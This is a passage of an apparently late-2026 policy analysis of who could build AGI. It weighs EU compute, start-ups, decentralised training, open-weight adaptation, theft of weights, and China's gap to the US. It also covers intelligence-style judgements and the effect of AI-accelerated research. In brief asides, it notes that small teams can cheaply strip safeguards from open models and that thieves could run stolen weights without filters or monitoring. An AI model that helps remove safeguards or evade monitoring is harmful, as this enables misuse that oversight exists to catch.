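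The memo puts the EU's share of the world's AI computing power at 5%. If that share held at the end of 2025, the EU had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is far more than one training run needs, but American cloud companies own many of them. The EU also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. If each chip at least matched an H100 and all five sites worked together efficiently, they could finish a run of 1.5×10^27 operations in about three months.

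Abecassis and colleagues also count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. They hope that a well-funded public project could bring many of them home. The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes a French or Canadian researcher who has worked in California for 20 years. Citations are also a poor measure of who can manage a very large training run.

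Costs are rising faster than the memo projected. It put the cost of the leading cluster at $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At $18,000 per H100-equivalent, the chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 would already cost about $20 billion. The memo also cites OpenAI's announced spending of more than $100 billion a year on Stargate. Matching that for four years would cost over $400 billion, compared with the EU's commitments of just over €20 billion. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the project need not match American spending, because better methods let DeepSeek and Mistral come close for less. But both are still followers, and Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of relying partly on distillation.

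Governments would also have to agree on where to build. Each member would want a data centre and jobs, but the memo recommends only a few core sites so that researchers work together. It suggests letting appointed leaders act without constant votes, which is sensible but difficult when taxpayers in ten countries are paying. The project would also need American chips, at least at first, and the US government might refuse to supply a competitor.

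A joint programme that pooled these resources could pass the loose tests, and perhaps the strict means test, by the end of 2028. It would need to start soon. Epoch AI finds that worldwide sales of AI computing power double every nine months, so a cluster ordered today will make up a much smaller share of the total when it opens in two years than it would today.

### Bargaining for access

The alternative to building their own models is for countries to bargain with American companies for the right to use theirs. Chatham House doubts that the EU will lead at the frontier, and advises countries to specialise, align with a superpower, share resources or hedge between suppliers. A country that specialises becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC is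 the largest contract chipmaker. Chatham House suggests trading such strengths for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power.

For most governments, hosting American companies' chips is much cheaper than building a frontier model. A company with billions of dollars of chips in a foreign country also has a reason to oppose restrictions that would provoke its host.

The US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 are the best argument against relying on such deals, because a contract with Anthropic could not have overridden them. The immediate loss was modest, though. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 60 that month, the best model still available at 56, and the best open-weight models at 44. Users therefore lost four points, but would have lost 16 if every closed model had been withdrawn.

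The better approach depends on the kind of cut-off a government fears. Contracts with several suppliers and a good open-weight model would protect reasonably well against a dispute over one product, but poorly against a US decision to keep AGI for itself. In that case, only a country or group that could build its own AGI would be safe from exclusion.

Specialists such as ASML and TSMC could not build an AGI, but if they stopped supplying the leaders, they could delay the first one by far more than a candidate such as Mistral could. The delay would come slowly because existing chips would keep running, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would suffer heavy losses.

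### Independent companies

A start-up without government help can afford a serious training run. Renting the computing power for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the $1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised would pay for seven such runs if it spent nothing on experiments or staff. The company could reach the frontier sooner if its founders had an idea that needed less computing power.

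A start-up founded by experienced researchers would probably rent its computing power, which leaves it vulnerable. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A government that can order these companies to close an account can stop most start-ups within days. Such start-ups therefore fail the strict means test, though they pass the loose one and often pass the strict aim test. One or two could pass the closeness test within two years.

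### Volunteers training together

People who don't trust large companies have tried to train models by combining chips over the internet. The start-up Prime Intellect completed INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, in November 2024, using chips on three continents. The largest decentralised run reported by early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and contributors earned cryptocurrency.

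A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token of training data. Covenant-72B learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8×10^23 operations

That is about 0.5% of the compute in a run of 10^26 operations, and less than 0.2% of the compute in a run of 3×10^26. The same formula gives 6×10^22 operations for INTELLECT-1, so the largest decentralised run grew about eightfold in 16 months. At that rate, a decentralised project would reach 10^26 operations in the second half of 2029, by which time frontier runs would be larger.

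Contributors to decentralised projects have to exchange large updates over ordinary connections, and the system must cope with people who leave or send bad data. The "volunteers" tend to be companies with racks of expensive chips, because home computers rarely have enough memory. These projects pass the loose test of aim but fail the other two tests, and will probably still fail both in two years. A state or company that used the same methods across its own data centres would be a much more serious candidate.

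### Users who build on open weights

Open-weight models let anyone start from a model that cost someone else hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the ten best open-weight models in April 2026 all came from Chinese laboratories. Mistral has since released Large 4, a strong European alternative with about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model fits on two servers with eight H100s each, which cost about $400,000 to buy or $32 an hour to rent.

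Adapting a model can be cheaper still. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers, each pass through the 4 billion tokens took about 8×10^20 operations, which costs roughly $1,000 at $2 an hour per chip. Epoch AI estimated that R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much computation. A small team can therefore afford to add a skill or remove safeguards, but developing the underlying ability remains far beyond its budget.

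A team that relies on another developer's open-weight model passes a loose test of closeness to AGI as soon as it downloads the model, but it keeps passing only while that developer continues to publish weights. These teams matter a great deal for hacking and other misuse, but not as candidates to build AGI.

### Thieves

A criminal group that stole the weights of a closed model would be in a similar position, but with a better model. Holding a model with three trillion parameters would take about 40 H100s, plus a few more for working memory. Six servers would be enough, at a cost of about $1.2 million. The group could run the model without filters or monitoring and sell access to others.

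A country that stole a model's weights could not easily make the next version. The weights don't contain the training data, the record of failed experiments or the software that kept tens of thousands of chips working together. The country would also need the chips themselves.

If the stolen model were itself an AGI, the gap between having a model and being able to make one would shrink. The AGI could explain how to prepare the data, write the training software and plan the experiments, replacing many of the experts the thief lacked. A gang with 48 chips would still have almost no computing power for those experiments, but a state with 100,000 could pass the means test within months of the theft, even if it previously had no AI programme worth watching.

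## Reaching a judgement and revising it

China's best released models were five to seven months behind the American frontier in the summer of 2026, but its stock of chips alone would suggest a gap of two or three years. An analyst has to combine such conflicting indicators into one judgement and know what evidence would change it.

### Why the indicators disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Chips, staff and money are leading indicators because they change before a programme's models do. A company that orders chips today may wait months for delivery, then spend three months on training and more time on testing, so the order may not affect a released model for a year. Released models are a lagging indicator because they depend on the chips and staff the developer had when it trained them. Chinese models could look close in December 2026 even if the November restrictions have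 already set back the next generation.

Timing can't explain everything, because China has been short of chips for years. In April, Epoch AI tentatively suggested that the gap in models had stayed about the same because the gap in computing power had too. If that is right, falling further behind in chips should eventually put China further behind in models.

Adding the indicators into one score can hide a programme's weaknesses. Suppose an analyst gives marks out of ten for models, chips, staff and money. A programme with 8, 2, 8 and 2 gets the same total as one with 5 for everything, but the first is much more likely to fall further behind if the leading programme stops it from copying. A total also lets a strength make up for the lack of something essential, even though excellent researchers can't train a frontier model without chips.

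Analysts do better to keep the indicators separate and ask which explanation each one supports. Chinese laboratories may be close to the frontier because they are skilled or because they copy. A six-month gap fits both explanations, so it can't help an analyst choose between them. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.4 after distillation became harder is some evidence of skill, while the delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence of dependence on copying.

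### Probability and confidence

American intelligence agencies have rules for writing such judgements. The main ones are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The directive gives each probability term a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
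| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from probability and depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% forecast for a match between two unfamiliar football teams deserves low confidence, because a little information about the teams could change it a lot.

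The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse them. A paper from National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, illustrates the difference with two invented countries. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, and add that they have moderate confidence in this judgement. But it makes no sense to call the invasion almost certain and then express low confidence, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty.

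The same paper criticises how the agencies use confidence levels. The directive doesn't define them, so agencies apply different criteria, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default. A reader learns more if the analyst explains the basis for the confidence level.

ODNI also requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and what follows if the assumption is wrong. They should identify events that would change their judgement and explain any change from earlier judgements.

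### A model judgement on China

The evidence on December 5, 2026 looks like this:

| Indicator | Position |
|---|---|
| Released models | 5.3 months behind in July and 6.8 by September on Epoch AI's index |
| Difficult tasks | Uneven; Kimi K3 was weak at hacking, but GLM-5.3 did much better weeks later |
| Unreleased models | Stronger American ones exist; little is known about Chinese ones |
| Chips | About 6–7% of the world's AI computing power |
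| Staff | Able to train frontier teams at home |
| Money | Six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue |
| Independence | Untested; no leading laboratory has worked without American models |
| Aim | Several companies want AGI; the government treats it as a research option |
| Hidden work | No sign of a large secret project, but searches could miss a smaller one |

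The revenue figure comes from Epoch AI. It matters because revenue pays for the next generation of chips, though Alibaba and other large companies can also use profits from their older businesses.

An analyst could reach this judgement:

- A Chinese programme is very unlikely (5–20%) to build AGI first if American companies keep roughly their present pace.
- A Chinese programme is likely (55–80%) to build AGI within 18 months of the first.

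The first probability starts from the earlier estimate that a follower seven months behind would finish first no more than about one time in three. China's chance should be lower, because its shortage of chips makes it more likely to fall further behind than to catch up. The 18 months is the middle of the range that Anthropic expects if Washington stops both distillation and access to American chips. It is doubtful that Washington will stop both completely, so China will probably trail by less than that.

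Confidence in the forecast of who will be first is moderate, because evaluators using different methods find roughly the same gap and the difference in chips is too large to be a counting error. Confidence in the 18-month forecast is low, because nobody has seen how fast Chinese laboratories would improve on their own.

The most important assumption is that AI will not speed up American research much more than Chinese research. If it does, 18 months could be far too short. An analyst writing in late July, just after K3's release, might reasonably have given China a better chance of being first. Since then the United States has restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres, and American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

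On this judgement China is a candidate, though more as a close follower than a likely winner. Its companies pass the strict aim test, but their result on a six-month closeness test depends on the date of the latest release. Whether they have sufficient means depends on the size of the training run. A developer with a tenth of China's chips could finish a run of 3×10^26 operations within a year, but not one of 1.5×10^27.

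### How earlier estimates turned out

Estimates of China's position have been wrong in both directions:

| Date | Claim | What followed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two to three years behind | A Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months | Underrated China |
| January 2025 | Nearly level after DeepSeek-R1 | About four months behind, then almost eight by December | Overrated China |
| Spring 2026 | About eight months behind | 5.3 months behind in July | Slightly underrated China, if read as a forecast |
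| July 2026 | Level, or weeks behind | 5.3 months behind, then 6.8 by September | Overrated China |
| November 2026 | May fall up to nine months behind | Not yet known | Not yet known |

Early estimates of the American lead gave too much weight to chips and to the surprise of ChatGPT. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in late 2022, when Washington introduced its first controls on advanced chips, some experts put the lead at three years or more. They may have been right about chips, but Chinese developers could learn about models from published papers and open weights, which the controls did not cover.

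Investors made the opposite mistake in January 2025. DeepSeek's rise wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to Gul's article. R1 was close to OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, which no Chinese model had passed by the end of the year. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. Investors treated an unusually good moment for China as if it would last. Some also feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but American companies then spent far more on them.

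CAISI's spring 2026 estimate of eight months was a good measurement of one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It was a mistake to read it as a forecast for the whole country, because the next big advance came from another company, Moonshot. As Gul points out, China has dozens of strong developers, so the best Chinese model in six months may come from a company that few analysts are watching.

UK AISI handled this problem well. In July it found open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But it warned that the finding did not predict whether these models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later results justified the caution, as K3 did poorly on cyber tasks and GLM-5.3 did well a few weeks after that.

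Anthropic's record that spring was mixed. In May it said the American lead was "at least several months", which was correct but too vague to be useful. It also thought Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private, but Moonshot and Z.ai both published the weights of leading models that summer.

The boldest claim came in July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* announced that K3 had reset the race overnight. Its main evidence was votes on Arena, where K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and other user interfaces, and had passed Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had written that K3 toppled the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. Fedasiuk sounded less certain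 when speaking to Chow, saying "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on".

Other results available that week were less dramatic. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third, at about the level of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, described the gap more accurately in September as "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, 2026, *As the world debates the risks of AI*).

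The November forecasts followed more good news for China. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind the best American model, and DeepSeek came second on a cybersecurity test, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). K3 was also three points behind the leader in July, although Artificial Analysis has since changed its index. Ahmed's estimate of "up to nine months" relies on leading indicators, as the 2023 estimates did, so it could prove too pessimistic in the same way. Analysts will be able to check it against the models released in the first half of 2027.

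An estimate of "seven months" each time would have been closer than all four of the earlier claims. This is partly hindsight, since seven months is the average that Epoch AI later calculated for much of the same period. But a long-run average is a good starting point, and an analyst should move only part of the way from it towards what a single impressive release suggests.

### What could move a programme on or off the list

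**Export controls.** Looser controls would take about a year to affect released models, because companies would first have to receive the chips, install them and train on them. A million H200s would raise China's end-2026 stock of roughly three million H100-equivalents by a third. Tighter controls also work slowly, because China keeps the chips it already has. They would matter most if the leading developers' training runs reached 1.5×10^27 operations in 2027, since most Chinese developers would then fail the means test unless they pooled their chips.

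**Better Chinese chips** are unlikely to change the list before 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's computing output to fall relative to Nvidia's by then if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A breakthrough in Chinese memory production would be the earliest sign that this forecast is wrong.

**A method that needs less computing** could add several countries to the list of candidates within months. If a new technique cut the computing needed for training tenfold, a run that now takes 3×10^26 operations would take only 3×10^25. The 4,000 chips that Mistral used for Large 4 could finish that in about three months, instead of more than two years. The leaders would probably copy the technique within weeks and use it on much larger runs, so the leading country might not change.

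The effects of a block on distillation should appear in the next generation of models, three to nine months later. Companies that do little research of their own would suffer most and might drop off the list. A partial block would have much less effect, because Moonshot has already switched from one American supplier to others.

If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing weights, their own abilities would not change, but teams that build on their models would fall further behind the frontier the longer they relied on the last open release. Evaluators would also have to test Chinese models through the developers' own services, where they could not be sure which model was answering. Commercial motives could explain such a change, since companies have switched in both directions before. Epoch AI notes that Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after R1's success, while Alibaba has recently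 leaned towards closed releases.

A war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop most production of advanced chips within weeks. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in semiconductor supply as the United States. The estimate uses tables of what industries buy from one another, so it describes the whole economy and not just AI. Existing chips would keep running, which favours the United States. If it had 32 million H100-equivalents and got no more for two years, while Huawei kept adding 0.9 million a year to China's three million, the United States would still have almost seven times as many as China. Its lead would be more at risk if the crisis also damaged data centres or led companies to divert chips to military work.

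### When AI speeds up AI research

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. This could turn a lead of months into a much larger one, because the leading programme would be the first to use better AI in its research.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Assume that:

- the leader is seven months ahead, and both sides have been improving at the same rate;
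- once a model reaches a certain level, it multiplies its developer's research speed by a fixed amount;
- the follower reaches that level seven months after the leader and can't copy anything in the meantime.

If the speed-up is threefold, the leader makes 21 months of ordinary progress in those seven months. The follower has only just reached the level at which the leader's research accelerated. How long it then needs to reach the leader's position at that moment depends on its own speed-up:

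| Leader's speed-up | Leader's advantage, in months of ordinary progress | Catch-up time if follower speeds up equally | If it speeds up half as much | If it doesn't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 | 7 months | 14 months | 14 months |
| 3 times | 21 | 7 months | 14 months | 21 months |
| 5 times | 35 | 7 months | 14 months | 35 months |

If both countries speed up equally, the gap stays at seven months, but the difference in ability becomes several times larger. One country's hackers could then have tools that the other's defenders can't understand. Analysts could not foresee this from the usual backward-looking figure.

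The gap in time grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader. That is a real danger for China, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. If American research runs at three times its old speed and Chinese research at one and a half times, the backward-looking gap grows from seven months to 13 within a year of China's speed-up.

The assumptions favour the leader in two ways. Chinese developers already use AI to write code, including American models when they can get them, so they would gain some speed before their own models reached the threshold. They could also steal the leader's models or methods. But the speed-up might keep growing as the models improve, which would help the leader more than the table shows.

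It is unclear how much AI-assisted research has sped up progress. In April Epoch AI described the gains as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. In September the best released model was no more capable than Epoch AI's existing trend predicted, so any speed-up over the summer was not yet visible in released models. It may be visible in the leading laboratories' unreleased models.

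### If American companies slow down

A deliberate American slowdown would have the opposite effect. Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run by six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei suggests that the government require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to control the pace.

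Lifland estimated the effect of each measure on the arrival of AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined here. In Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, the estimates are for superintelligence. The last two columns apply these delays to a seven-month American lead:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China is delayed half as much |
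|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | About 7 months | About 7 months |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks to 37 days | About 6 months | About 6.5 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months | 2–3.5 months | 4.5–5.3 months |

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would cause a delay of 126 days, or just over four months, which falls within the range in the last row. But both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new AI model. The effect is still limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

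For the delays, Lifland assumes that every leading American company takes part, and that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If Anthropic slowed down alone, another American company would take the lead and China's position would hardly change.

The last column allows for Chinese dependence on American models, which should slow Chinese companies when American ones slow down. Nobody has measured this effect, so "half" is only an illustration. The starting lead is uncertain too. If it were four months, the low end of the AI Futures Project's range, a five-month delay could put China in front.

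Lifland wants a much longer pause, during which the United States would try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This policy would depend heavily on up-to-date estimates of China's position, because a three-month error could use up most of the lead.

### Events that should change the judgement

An event should change a probability a lot only if it would be much more likely under one outcome than the other. Suppose an analyst gives China a 10% chance of being first, and thinks a certain result is four times as likely if China will be first as if it won't. The result would raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, and the probability from 10% to 31%. That would move the judgement from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

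| Event | Change in judgement |
|---|---|
| A new Chinese model matches an American one less than three months old on two independent indexes, including private tests | Raise the chance that China is first to "unlikely" |
| GLM-5.5 or Moonshot's next major model appears by March 2027, less than seven months behind | Assume that the November restrictions are weaker than reports suggested |
| No Chinese developer improves on the country's best model for nine months | Lower the chance of Chinese AGI within 18 months of the first to "roughly even" |
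| A Chinese company trains a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese chips | Raise confidence that China could continue alone |
| Washington allows the sale of a million or more advanced chips | Expect a smaller gap in about a year, not immediately |
| Beijing pools several companies' chips or staff | Treat the government as aiming at AGI, and recalculate training times for the combined chips |
| Several leading Chinese laboratories stop publishing weights at once | Lower confidence in estimates of the gap and look for signs of a central project |
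| An American company shows that AI has doubled its research speed | Lengthen the forward-looking gap, unless Chinese companies show similar gains |
| All leading American companies adopt a 60- to 90-day wait | Subtract two to five months from the expected American lead |
| A developer with fewer than 10,000 chips reaches the frontier without distillation | Test every country's means again |
| China or anyone else steals a leading model's weights | Treat the thief as level with that model, but leave its means unchanged |

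Analysts should reassess models every three months. They should update the chip count every six months, because customs records and company accounts appear more slowly. They should fully review official aims about once a year. Any event in the table should prompt an extra review of the indicators it affects.

The regular reviews should be held on fixed dates. An analyst who measures the gap only after a celebrated Chinese release will find it near its smallest, which is why the gap seemed to vanish in July. Each review should record the probabilities and the reasons for them, so that the next analyst can check which were wrong.
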